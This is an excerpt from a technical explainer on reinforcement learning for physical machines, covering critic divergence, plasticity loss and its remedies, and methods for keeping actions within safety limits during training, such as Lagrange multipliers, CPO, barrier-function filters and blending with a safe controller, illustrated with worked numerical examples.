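Normalization can sometimes replace a target network. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023), SAC without a slow target network scored almost nothing on two simulated robots. With layer normalization added, it did as well as ordinary SAC.

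Normalization can replace paired critics on some tasks but not others. On a hopping task, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues got better results with normalization and a single critic, probably because two critics were too pessimistic. On some other tasks, a single critic made learning unstable. They conclude that divergence and the bias from choosing high estimates are probably separate problems that both need to be addressed.

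### Errors that remain

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) shows how exploration can expose a critic's errors. Its example has one state, actions from −5 to 5, and two equal reward peaks at −2 and 2. The stored data covers only actions between −3 and 0, and the learner can't collect more.

SAC adds a bonus for random behaviour, weighted by $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the critic overrated actions outside the data, but the policy stayed narrow enough to find the peak at −2. With $\alpha=0.15$, the policy was broad enough to sample the overrated actions during training. The critic's values then diverged and the policy drifted away from both peaks. A learner that collects new data could correct some of these errors, but on a real machine it would have to try the overrated actions first.

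Layer normalization limits this divergence but does not fully prevent it. The researchers made policies more random wherever two critics disagreed, to make separate training runs produce similar behaviour. Across 18 simulated tasks, the strongest setting of this method reduced the performance of SAC with layer normalization by more than 10%, often because individual runs became unstable and failed. A version that also trained its critic on data from a learned model lost only about 5%. A team with one robot may get only one training run, so an occasional failure matters more to it than good average performance.

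More accurate value estimates don't guarantee better actions. In a constructed test in *CARE-VI* (2026), using a separate critic to score actions removed nearly all of the accumulated bias, but the chosen actions were still about as far from the best one as before. They improved only when the method also chose them more cautiously.

On a real machine, the simplest check is to record the critic's prediction at the start of each episode and compare it with the discounted return that follows. If rewards never exceed 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, no discounted return can exceed 100, so a critic that predicts 500 has almost certainly diverged, even allowing for SAC's entropy bonus.

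Neither check covers actions that the policy never takes. Disagreement between critics gives some warning about those, but two critics trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

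## Keeping the network able to learn during long runs

Accurate value estimates and limited updates help only if the network can still learn. Plasticity is a network's remaining ability to fit new targets after earlier training. Long training on changing data can reduce plasticity. If the policy then gets worse, it may never recover, even if good data arrives.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk with PPO for 50 million steps. Its average return rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode, although the task had not changed. The controller had forgotten a good policy, and its failure to relearn one suggested that it had lost plasticity.

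Most experiments on this task stop at about 3 million steps, too early to show the problem. A robot that makes 20 decisions per second would need about 42 hours to take that many steps. Plasticity loss therefore matters mainly for long simulated runs and for controllers that keep learning for days.

### How shifting data wears out a network

A new network has small random weights, and its neurons respond to different features of the input. Training on each later batch starts from the weights produced by training on the earlier batches.

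Dohare and colleagues trained image classifiers on thousands of two-class tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. Later tasks were no harder, but by the 2,000th the networks did little better than a linear model, and some did worse. Shifting data can therefore reduce plasticity even when the learner's behaviour doesn't affect the data. In reinforcement learning, changes in the policy shift the data further and also alter the returns that the critic has to predict.

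Three changes often accompany the loss. The weights grow, more neurons become inactive, and the remaining neurons' outputs become more alike.

A ReLU neuron is inactive if it outputs zero for every sample in a large batch. Its gradient is then zero, so training on that batch doesn't change its incoming weights. It can become active again if earlier layers change its inputs.

### Measuring plasticity and feature rank

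Feature rank measures how varied a layer's outputs are. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, recorded the outputs of the last hidden layer for a batch of states. They then counted the independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation:

$$\text{rank}=\min\left\{k:\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}v_j}>0.99\right\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $v_j$ is the variation along the $j$-th direction, starting with the largest (the $j$-th squared singular value of the matrix of outputs). If a layer of four neurons has variations of 90, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two directions cover 99.5% of the total, so the rank is 2.

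Rank and inactive neurons are indirect signs of plasticity. A direct test is to train a copy of the network on artificial targets for a fixed number of updates and measure how well it fits them. Moalla and colleagues used the outputs of a freshly initialised network as targets, and used the term "capacity loss" for the error that remained after training.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure the fraction of the error that training removes:

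$$\text{plasticity}=\frac{L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

Plasticity can be measured by training a copy of the network on targets made by adding random offsets to the network's current predictions. The offsets keep the starting error about the same each time, and plasticity is the fraction of that error that training removes. If training cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. If the same test later in the run cuts it only to 0.4, plasticity has fallen to 0.2. Because the test trains a copy, it can run while the original network controls the machine.

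### Rank loss and collapse in PPO

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four robots in the MuJoCo simulator: an ant, a humanoid, a hopping robot and a running robot. They tested each robot with both ReLU and tanh neurons, and ran every setting with five random seeds. They also varied the number of passes over each batch. More passes fit the network more closely to data that the next policy will make outdated, which strengthens the effect of the shift.

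| | Atari | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each run | 100 million frames | 5 million steps |
| Passes over each batch | 4, 6 or 8 | 10, 15 or 20 |
| Feature rank declined | 5 of 6 games | 7 of 8 robot and neuron combinations |
| Performance collapsed | 3 of 6 games | 3 of 4 robots |

The inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons grew larger in every task. Extra passes sped up this growth and the fall in rank, but PPO also collapsed in the game Phoenix with the standard four passes when the run was twice as long. The critic's rank was still high when the policy failed in that game, so a loss of rank in the critic doesn't explain the collapse.

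### Why a collapsed policy can look exploratory

Entropy measures how random a policy's choice of action is, and engineers often monitor it to check that a learner is still exploring. In the Atari collapses, entropy was high because the policy gave nearly equal probabilities to all actions, but those probabilities were the same in every state.

If all the neurons in the last hidden layer become inactive, the layer outputs zeros whatever the state. The action probabilities then depend only on the output layer's biases, so they are the same in every state. A useful check is to measure how much these probabilities differ between states, because average entropy can't distinguish this failure from healthy exploration.

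### Why clipping stops protecting the policy

Even in a healthy network, updates for some samples can push the probability ratios of others past PPO's clipping limits. This gets worse as the rank falls, because the features and gradients of different states become more alike.

Suppose only one feature still works, and it equals 1 in state $x$ and 3 in state $y$. The policy chooses between two actions, each with 50% probability in both states. The first action has a positive advantage in both, and the clip width is 0.2, so its probability should stop rising at 60%. It reaches this limit first in $y$, but updates for $x$ keep changing the same weights. By the time the probability reaches 60% in $x$, it is 77% in $y$.

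If the feature had opposite signs in the two states, raising the probability in one would lower it in the other. Moalla and colleagues simulated both cases. In the full training runs, probability ratios went furthest past the clipping limits when the features were close to collapse. While the features were still varied, rank had no clear link to how far the ratios moved.

After the collapse, the policy barely improved its objective on each new batch, and its capacity loss rose sharply. It was still trying many actions, so a lack of variety doesn't explain why it failed to recover.

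### Limiting how fast the features change

Moalla and colleagues tested a remedy called proximal feature optimization (PFO). It adds a penalty when the inputs $\phi$ to the last hidden layer's neurons move away from their values under the policy that collected the batch:

$$L_{\text{PFO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\|\phi_{\text{new}}(s_t)-\phi_{\text{old}}(s_t)\|^2\right]$$

PFO raised the feature rank, reduced the number of inactive neurons and kept the probability ratios closer to their limits. In the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, no run with PFO collapsed. The researchers hadn't tuned the penalty's strength, so better results may be possible.

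Letting the policy and critic share all but their output layers reduced collapses in the two games with frequent rewards, but it made performance collapse in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. Hiding 90% of the rewards in Phoenix made sharing harmful there too. A controller with a pass-or-fail reward is therefore probably safer with separate networks.

### Is rank loss a cause or a symptom?

An extreme loss of rank directly causes bad control, because a policy whose features are the same in every state can't respond to the state. The evidence that the gradual decline before it also harms control is weaker. Moalla and colleagues limit their causal claim mainly to the period around the collapse.

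Some of the paper's own results show that a fairly low rank can be harmless. Sharing layers in Phoenix and NameThisGame kept the rank low but reduced collapses. In the Atari games, trouble seemed to begin when the rank of a 512-neuron layer fell to single digits. PFO's success doesn't settle whether low rank causes collapse, since its penalty also limits how far each update moves the policy.

Plasticity can also fall for reasons that these measures don't capture. When Dohare and colleagues trained image classifiers with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the networks lost more plasticity than those trained without it, but their rank, weight size and share of inactive neurons were about the same. A falling rank is a good reason to run the direct test on a copy, but it doesn't prove that the network has lost plasticity.

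### Adam's oversized updates

Most deep reinforcement learning uses the Adam optimiser, which scales each update by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the standard settings, $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, the first average covers roughly the last 10 updates and the second roughly the last 1,000.

If a new batch makes the gradients much larger, the first average rises long before the second. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derive how large the updates then become. For a very large jump that lasts, the $n$-th update afterwards is bigger than normal by a factor of

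$$\frac{1-\beta_1^{\,n}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,n}}}$$

The first update is about 3.2 times its normal size, and the twelfth is about 6.6 times. Real jumps in gradient size are usually much smaller. When Ellis and colleagues trained PPO on Craftax, a survival game, gradients rose by an average of about 29% after each new batch, which by the same theory enlarges updates by at most 27%. But rare spikes can occur even when the average rise is small. Dohare and colleagues recorded the largest weight change in each million steps of the ant's training and found that standard Adam repeatedly made very large updates.

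One remedy is to set $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to the same value, so both averages cover the same period. An average can't exceed the root mean square of the same numbers with the same weights, so the update can't overshoot its normal size. With both values at 0.99, the ant performed much better than with standard PPO, but it still lost plasticity as training went on.

Ellis and colleagues propose a different fix, Adam-Rel. Adam counts its updates from the start of training and uses the count to correct for its averages starting at zero. Adam-Rel resets this count for each new batch but keeps the averages. After a very large jump in the gradients, the updates stay close to their normal size. If the gradients don't change, the first update is about 32% of its normal size and the sixteenth about 15%, so the method also has the effect of lowering the learning rate within each batch.

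With PPO, Adam-Rel beat standard Adam on 33 of 55 Atari games. With DQN on ten games, it reached 66% of human performance, compared with 29% for Adam. Resetting the averages as well as the count gave only 24%, so the old averages seem to contain useful information.

For a robot that will learn for days, equal $\beta$ values have more direct evidence than Adam-Rel. They brought no improvement in Ellis and colleagues' PPO tests, but those tests used ordinary training lengths, whereas Dohare and colleagues trained far beyond the usual stopping point. Ellis and colleagues also report no results for Adam-Rel on continuous control.

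### Too little exploration noise

A policy that becomes too precise may also lose plasticity. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies PPO policies that draw actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. As in the pump example, the gradient for the mean contains $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. The distance $a-\mu$ is typically about $\sigma$, so the gradient scales as $1/\sigma$. The sharpest curvature of the loss scales as $1/\sigma^2$.

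If $\sigma$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, gradients become about 10 times larger and the curvature about 100 times larger. A learning rate that was safe earlier can then be much too high. Grieco and colleagues think this explains part of the benefit of equal $\beta$ values, which make Adam respond less strongly to growing gradients.

Their theory suggests scaling Adam's learning rate with $\sigma^2$. In this example, that means cutting it to a hundredth, which would leave the controller slow to adapt if the machine changed. Setting a minimum for $\sigma$ avoids this but makes the actions less precise.

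The proofs cover policies with the same $\sigma$ in every state and depend on several assumptions about the gradients. The researchers report that their findings held when they trained policies to adapt to new tasks and ran them on a real seven-joint robot arm. They note that there is still no consensus on what causes plasticity loss, and that most proposed causes have known counterexamples.

### More varied data for each update

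The way a learner collects a batch also affects how long its network stays able to learn. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for PPO to collect 1,024 steps on ten Atari games. Running 128 copies of the game for 8 steps each covered more varied situations and gave better results than running 8 copies for 128 steps each.

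Runs with more copies also had a higher feature rank, fewer inactive neurons and smaller weights. Doubling the number of passes over each batch normally made performance worse, but doubling the number of copies too, which also doubled the batch size, completely offset the harm.

A single robot can't run 128 copies of itself, but it can start its episodes from varied positions and collect more data before each update. At 20 decisions per second, however, collecting a batch of 32,768 steps takes 27 minutes.

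### Giving recent data more weight

Off-policy learners face a different problem, because new data makes up a shrinking share of a growing replay buffer. After 1,000 equally long episodes, the next one adds only about 0.1% of the data. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, show that the new data's contribution to the gradient shrinks in the same proportion. Their method, sample weight decay, draws recent steps more often:

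$$w_i=\max\left(w_{\min},\,1-\frac{\text{age}_i}{T}\right)$$

With a buffer of 100,000 steps, $T=20{,}000$ and $w_{\min}=0.1$, the newest 1,000 steps make up 5.4% of the training samples, compared with 1% under uniform sampling. The researchers report better learning with TD3, SAC and Double DQN.

The theory fits a growing buffer better than a full one. Once the buffer is full, each new step replaces an old one, so each new step's share of the data stops shrinking. The theory's second term, which covers changes in the critic's targets, doesn't shrink as the buffer grows.

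The method can make the controller less safe because it samples old data less often. In this example, the share of samples from any block of 1,000 steps more than 18,000 steps old falls from 1% to 0.55%. If that block contains the only records of a dangerous failure, the learner trains on them about half as often. Reserving a fixed share of each batch for failures would prevent this.

### When the learner's condition affects its next tasks

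Some training programmes choose tasks according to the learner's current performance. This adds another feedback loop, because a learner whose network has degraded gets different tasks next. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues studied this in Kinetix, a simulator that generates varied physics tasks (*Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, 2026).

One tested method prioritises tasks where the critic underestimated the outcome. On the most complex tasks, it continued to favour tasks that the learner rarely solved and learned little from. Meanwhile, the network's weights grew, its feature rank fell, and the critic became worse at ranking outcomes.

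Two changes to the learner improved results while the method for choosing tasks stayed the same: weight clipping, which keeps every weight within a fixed range, and a critic that predicts probabilities for different ranges of return instead of a single number. Weight clipping accounted for most of the gain on the most complex tasks. Obando-Ceron and colleagues say this gain doesn't prove that growing weights caused the decline.

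### Plateaus with other causes

A learner can stop improving while its network still works well. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on 512 simulated robots with different bodies. When performance levelled off, they kept the same network but tightened the limit on how far each new policy could move from earlier ones. Learning resumed immediately and reached the same level as in runs that had used the stricter limit from the start. Relaxing the limit in a good run brought performance back down.

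The stalled networks could still learn, but the policy had been moving too far on noisy data and kept overshooting better solutions. Stricter limits on policy changes or larger batches fix this. With over a million parallel environments, PPO continued to improve on Kinetix for up to a trillion steps. A single robot making 20 decisions per second would need almost 1,600 years to collect that much data, so stricter limits are more practical for physical robots.

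Bordne and Biedenkapp added sensor noise to three simulated walking and running tasks, then trained SAC for a million steps, resetting all its networks every 200,000 steps. Resets generally helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with sensor noise on all three. But no method they tested had a clear advantage on the humanoid at the highest noise level. In the hardest settings, diverging value estimates did more damage than gradual plasticity loss. Comparing the critic's predictions with actual returns can help distinguish the two problems.

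### What each remedy costs on a running machine

A full reset gives the learner a new network with full plasticity but no skill until it has trained. An off-policy learner can retrain the network from the replay buffer. PPO keeps no large buffer, so Dohare and colleagues warn that a reset would return PPO to its starting performance. At 20 decisions per second, resetting every 200,000 steps would interrupt a robot about once every three hours.

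The old policy can stay in control while the new network trains on stored data. However, the new network then learns only from data that other policies generated, which worked badly in Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments with passive learners. It would need some supervised practice at controlling the system before taking over.

Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which replaces only a few neurons at a time. It gives new random incoming weights to the neurons that contribute least to the next layer and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the new neurons don't affect the policy's actions at first. In the ant's network, which had 256 neurons per layer, the method replaced about one neuron per layer every 39 updates.

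Replacing neurons during training, combined with a mild penalty on large weights, kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps. The penalty alone had to be ten times stronger to prevent the decline, and the ant then got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. The combined method was sensitive to how often it replaced neurons, so that rate needs tuning in simulation first.

| Remedy | Interruption to control | Main cost |
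|---|---|---|
| Equal $\beta$ values or Adam-Rel | None | Smaller updates can slow learning |
| Penalty on feature changes | None | Extra computation and a setting to tune |
| Penalty on large weights | None | Can hold the policy at a mediocre level |
| Replacing little-used neurons | Little, if the rate is low | Sensitive to the replacement rate |
| More weight on recent data | None | Old failures appear less often in training |
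| Larger, more varied batches | Longer waits between updates | More machine time or more machines |
| Full reset | Large temporary drop in performance | Retraining, stored data and supervised practice |

Changing Adam's settings is a sensible first step, because it needs no extra data and doesn't disturb the policy in control. If performance still levels off, the direct plasticity test on a copy can help decide what to do next. If the copy fits new targets about as well as the network did early in training, the run probably needs smaller policy changes or better data. If it fits them much worse, replacing little-used neurons is less disruptive than a full reset.

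## Keeping actions within safety limits during training

A learning controller keeps trying new policies as it improves, and any of them may break a safety limit. Many safe reinforcement learning methods are designed only to produce a final policy that stays within the limits, which is enough in a simulator. When a robot learns on real hardware, every policy it tries must stay within them, because a collision in the first hour does as much damage as one after training.

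### A limit on expected cost

The usual formulation gives the learner a cost as well as a reward at each step, for example 1 if the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The learner then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ is the expected total cost of an episode, and $d$ is the limit.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still fail badly on rare occasions. With $d=0.1$, a policy may touch an obstacle once in every ten episodes, or never in 99 episodes and ten times in the next.

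### Why Lagrange multipliers oscillate

The most common approach turns the limit into a penalty. The learner maximises $J_r-\lambda(J_c-d)$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on cost. After each round of training, the algorithm raises the price if the measured cost $\hat J_c$ was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big)$$

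Suppose a robot has $10-\lambda$ collisions per 100 episodes when the penalty per collision is $\lambda$, and the limit is 5 collisions per 100 episodes. A penalty of 5 meets the limit exactly. With a step size of $\eta=1$ and an up-to-date estimate of the collision rate, the algorithm reaches this penalty in one update.

In practice the estimate often lags, because it averages over past episodes or comes from a critic that hasn't caught up with the policy. If it is just one round old, the price never settles:

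| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price $\lambda$ | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Collisions per 100 episodes | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The robot exceeds the limit in two rounds of each six-round cycle, but the average would not show this because it is exactly 5 over each cycle.

Reducing $\eta$ to 0.25 stops the oscillation in this example. The multiplier then rises slowly, and collisions fall from 10 to 8.75, 7.5 and 6.6, but they stay above the limit throughout the decline. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) warns that violations during training are inevitable if the multiplier starts below its optimal value. PACT, described earlier, avoids a changing multiplier by tightening its constraints on a schedule.

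### Limiting the cost of every update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), published in 2017, adds a cost limit to the trust-region update described earlier:

$$\max_{\pi'}\;L_\pi(\pi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad L^c_\pi(\pi')\le d,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')\big]\le\delta$$

$L^c_\pi$ predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's data, just as $L_\pi$ predicts its return, so it has the same weakness. In the earlier gripper example, suppose that gripping firmly from the side crushes the object. If an update made the robot always grip this way, it would crush every object, but $L^c_\pi$ would predict only one crushed object per 100 attempts because the old policy rarely came from the side. The KL limit rules out such a large jump, but smaller errors remain. Mestres and colleagues note that the exact version of CPO guarantees safety at every update, while the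 practical version uses approximations that may cause it to break the safety limit.

Their own method, RL-SGF, leaves more room for error. Let $V$ be the expected cost minus the limit, so that safe policies have a negative $V$. A change $\Delta$ to the policy's parameters must satisfy

$$\alpha h V+\nabla V^\top\Delta+\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2h}\le 0$$

The first two terms limit an update to using a fraction $\alpha h$ of the remaining margin. The third term grows with the size of the update and accounts for errors in the linear prediction.

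Mestres and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated robots that had to drive around five obstacles. The first robot could move in any direction and started with a safe policy. The second had to turn before changing direction and started with a random policy, which was usually unsafe. The table shows the share of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit, averaged over five runs.

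| Method | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier starting at 0 | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| Multiplier starting at 4 | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| CPO | 99.88% | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | 99.83% |

For the first robot, each run had 1,500 updates. With the multiplier starting at 0, about 1,100 of the policies were unsafe, compared with about two for CPO and fewer than one for RL-SGF. RL-SGF also finished with the highest return on both robots.

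The cost limits in this comparison guarantee little safety, however. The first robot's limit guarantees only about a 50% probability of avoiding the obstacles in an episode, and only if later costs count as much as earlier ones. The second robot's limit is too loose for the same formula to guarantee anything. Collisions may have been much rarer than these limits allow.

RL-SGF's guarantee requires a small enough step size and enough episodes per update to estimate the cost accurately. With too few episodes, an unsafe policy can look safe. The guarantee also applies to only one update at a time. By a simple calculation, each update needs about a 99.997% chance of being safe to give a 95% chance that all 1,500 are safe.

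Methods that limit expected cost can also have many violations at the end of training. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on four simulated navigation tasks. Over the last 10% of training, the episode violation rate was 5% to 50% for CPO and 3% to 48% for PPO. Some of these violations may have been within the cost those methods permit.

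In the paper that introduced it, CCPO had violation rates between 0.3% and 4.9%. The method estimates the long-term risk of violations from each state. When an update that raises the return would also raise this risk, CCPO removes the conflicting part of the update. The proof that return and safety both then improve assumes exact gradients. Learners have only noisy estimates of the gradients, so an update can still make the policy less safe.

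### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks individual actions instead of averages, and replaces any that are unsafe. Many filters use a control barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. At each step, the filter works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the rate $\dot h$ at which $h$ would change under that action.
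3. If $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$, the filter accepts the action.
4. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that meets this condition.

The condition lets the system approach the limit, but more slowly as it gets closer. With a larger $\alpha$, the filter intervenes later.

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall and must stop before a line on the floor. Let $h$ be the distance to the line in metres, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. Since $h$ shrinks at the robot's speed $v$, the condition is $v\le h$. The policy always proposes 3 m/s. The filter accepts this at 4 metres from the line, but lowers it to 2 m/s at 2 metres. After a step of 0.1 seconds, the robot is 1.8 metres away and may drive at 1.8 m/s. Each such step covers 10% of the remaining distance, so the robot never crosses the line.

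This calculation assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s every second, so it needs 2.25 metres to stop from 3 m/s. The filter first intervenes 3 metres from the line. If the robot then brakes as hard as it can, it stops with 0.75 metres to spare. With $\alpha=2$, the filter would not intervene until 1.5 metres from the line, and the robot would stop 0.75 metres past it.

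Hao and colleagues distinguish between being safe now and being able to stay safe. At 1.5 metres and 3 m/s, the robot hasn't crossed the line, but no action can stop it in time. The solution is to include the stopping distance in the barrier function:

$$h=D-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $D$ is the distance to the line and $b$ is the strongest possible braking. At 3 metres and 3 m/s, $h$ is now 0.75. With $\alpha=1$, the filter requires the robot to brake at 1.5 m/s². It requires full braking only when $h$ reaches zero, and never asks for more than the brakes can deliver.

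The guarantee now depends on knowing $b$. If a wet floor halves the braking force and the filter still uses the old value of $b$, a robot approaching at 3 m/s slides about 0.3 metres past the line. A wrong distance reading would have a similar effect. A filter on real hardware therefore needs a margin for sensor errors, delays and weaker braking than expected.

### Training a humanoid with a filter, then removing it

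In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a filter only during simulated training. They wanted the policy itself to learn safe behaviour, because a filter on a real humanoid needs computing time and accurate estimates of the robot's state. They also added a penalty for proposing actions that break the barrier condition or differ from the filtered action.

The filter needs no optimisation software because it can satisfy its single barrier condition simply by removing just enough of the proposed velocity in the unsafe direction. This takes so little computation that the filter could run in 4,096 copies of the simulator at once. The researchers also proved that a condition designed for continuous time nearly holds in a simulator that moves in small steps, typically 0.01 seconds or less. If the steps are too long, the system can cross the limit between two checks.

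They first trained policies to steer a moving point around obstacles, then tested each one in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training method | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only a filter can come to depend on it. When the filter was removed, that policy did worse than one trained without a filter. The penalty accounted for nearly all of the final policy's safety in this test, while the filter mainly helped during training by preventing violations and speeding up learning. Training with the filter made more difference under random disturbances, where the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded 91.7% of the time without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

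On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the trained policy avoided obstacles even when the operator's commands steered the robot toward them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, while a policy trained without the filter and penalty caught its feet on the steps and stumbled. These were demonstrations, without success rates over many trials. The real robot ran without a filter, so the barrier function's guarantee no longer applied. In the simpler simulated task, the best policy failed in 73 of 1,000 layouts when it ran without a filter. A robot that is still learning on hardware should therefore keep its filter.

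### When many proposals become one action

A filter also changes the learner's data. When the robot is one metre from the line, the first filter in the warehouse example reduces proposed speeds of 1.5, 2 and 3 m/s to 1 m/s. The robot ends up in the same place and receives the same reward in all three cases, so the data doesn't show that 1.5 m/s was closer to a safe speed than 3 m/s. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

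The result resembles the pump with a dead zone. If every proposal in a batch is too fast, the executed speeds are identical, and the learner can't infer from the returns that it should slow down. It loses information only in the direction of the filter's correction, so the robot can still learn whether to turn left or right.

The damage depends on how the learning algorithm treats the filter:

- If the algorithm treats the filter as part of the machine, the critic has to learn that all the unsafe proposals have the same value. A perfect critic would give the policy no reason to change. A real critic is imperfect, and its errors can leave a slope that happens to help.
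- If the algorithm treats the filter as the policy's last layer, it calculates the policy's gradient through the filter. This gradient is exactly zero in the direction of the correction, however good the critic is.

Both arrangements produce identical updates in some algorithms, such as A2C, that draw random actions and use a critic that evaluates only states.

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for the size of the correction from the reward:

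$$r'=r-w\,\|a_{\text{proposed}}-a_{\text{executed}}\|^2$$

With $w=1$, the three proposals above lose 0.25, 1 and 4 points, so the rewards again show which is closest to safe. When the filter is part of the policy, this penalty can't restore the missing gradient. One alternative adds the size of the correction directly to the policy's training loss. This moves proposals to the edge of the safe range, but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict all future penalties, which can also move proposals inside that range.

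Tests of these remedies covered four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With TD3 and no remedy, treating the filter as part of the machine usually worked better than treating it as part of the policy, which failed to converge in several runs. Both remedies for a filter in the policy improved that approach's results on all four tasks. The better of the two always matched or beat the reward penalty, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time as treating the filter as part of the machine.

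With A2C, the reward penalty helped a lot on the two balancing tasks and slightly on energy management, but made navigation slightly worse. Good navigation routes pass close to the obstacles, so caution hurts performance more there. These results use the best of four penalty weights for each task. With TD3, a weight that was too large could make performance on the pendulum task much worse.

For a learner on real equipment, the reward penalty is the best first choice because it leaves the algorithm unchanged. The log should contain both the proposed and the executed action, to show how often the filter changes an action. If it changes as many late in training as early on, the policy hasn't learned the limits. However, even with a penalty, the training data won't include the violations that the filter prevents, so the policy can't learn from them.

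### Blending with a controller that is known to be safe

Many machines already have a controller that is safe but not very good. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, combine such a controller with a learner. Their method, RL-AR, executes a weighted average of the two proposed actions:

$$a=\beta(s)\,a_{\text{safe}}+(1-\beta(s))\,a_{\text{learner}}$$

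The safe action comes from a regulator that uses an approximate model to plan several steps ahead within the limits. The weight $\beta$ depends on the state and starts close to 1 everywhere, so the regulator mostly determines the action at first. A small network then lowers the weight wherever the critic predicts a higher return from the learner's action. The weight tends to stay high in states the system seldom visits, because they have little influence on this network's training.

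The table shows how many of the first 100 training episodes ended in failure on four simulated systems, averaged over five runs. The first two systems control a patient's blood sugar, the first with one hormone and the second with two.

| Method | One hormone | Two hormones | Chemical reactor | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator plus a learned correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
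| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100 | 21.8 |
| SAC | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

CPO did far worse here than in the navigation tests. It started without a safe policy, so it had to fail before it could learn to avoid failures. These tests also counted any crossing of a limit as a failure, whereas the navigation study only compared an average cost with a limit. Pretraining CPO and SAC in the approximate model reduced their failures but did not eliminate them.

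RL-AR depends on a safe regulator. Tian and colleagues tested this by changing two parameters of the simulated patient while the regulator kept its old model. Failures appeared only when both parameters were below about 40% of their assumed values. In the worst cases, all of the first 100 episodes failed. The regulator's wrong model caused these failures, and the system recovered only after the learner had adapted enough to correct for it.

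Averaging two safe actions can also produce an unsafe one. If the regulator steers left around an obstacle and the learner steers right, the average may go straight into it. The theory limits how much the learner can lower the expected return while $\beta$ is close to 1, but it doesn't rule out such cases. If the learner becomes optimal, the best value of $\beta$ is zero, so the regulator no longer protects the system. A safety filter applied after blending would cover both situations.

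### Lyapunov functions and wrong models

A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its target and shrinks over time under a stable controller. For the adaptive controller discussed earlier, with the system $x(t+1)=1.2\,x(t)+u(t)$, the squared deviation $x^2$ can serve as the Lyapunov function. The rule $u=-x$ reduces $x^2$ by 96% at each step. The rule $u=-3x$ more than triples $x^2$ at each step, so a learner that accepted only rules that shrink $x^2$ would reject this rule.

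But this check works only if the model is correct. With the drifted estimates from the earlier example, $u=-3x$ looks excellent, so it would pass the check and the burst would still happen.

For complicated systems, engineers usually can't write down a suitable function, so some methods train a neural network to represent one. The function's value must decrease as the system moves from any state in the region, but training covers only a sample of states. A simple check with 20 values for each of ten state variables would need about 10 trillion tests, plus a bound on what can happen between the tested points. If the condition fails at an untested state, the system can leave the supposedly safe region.

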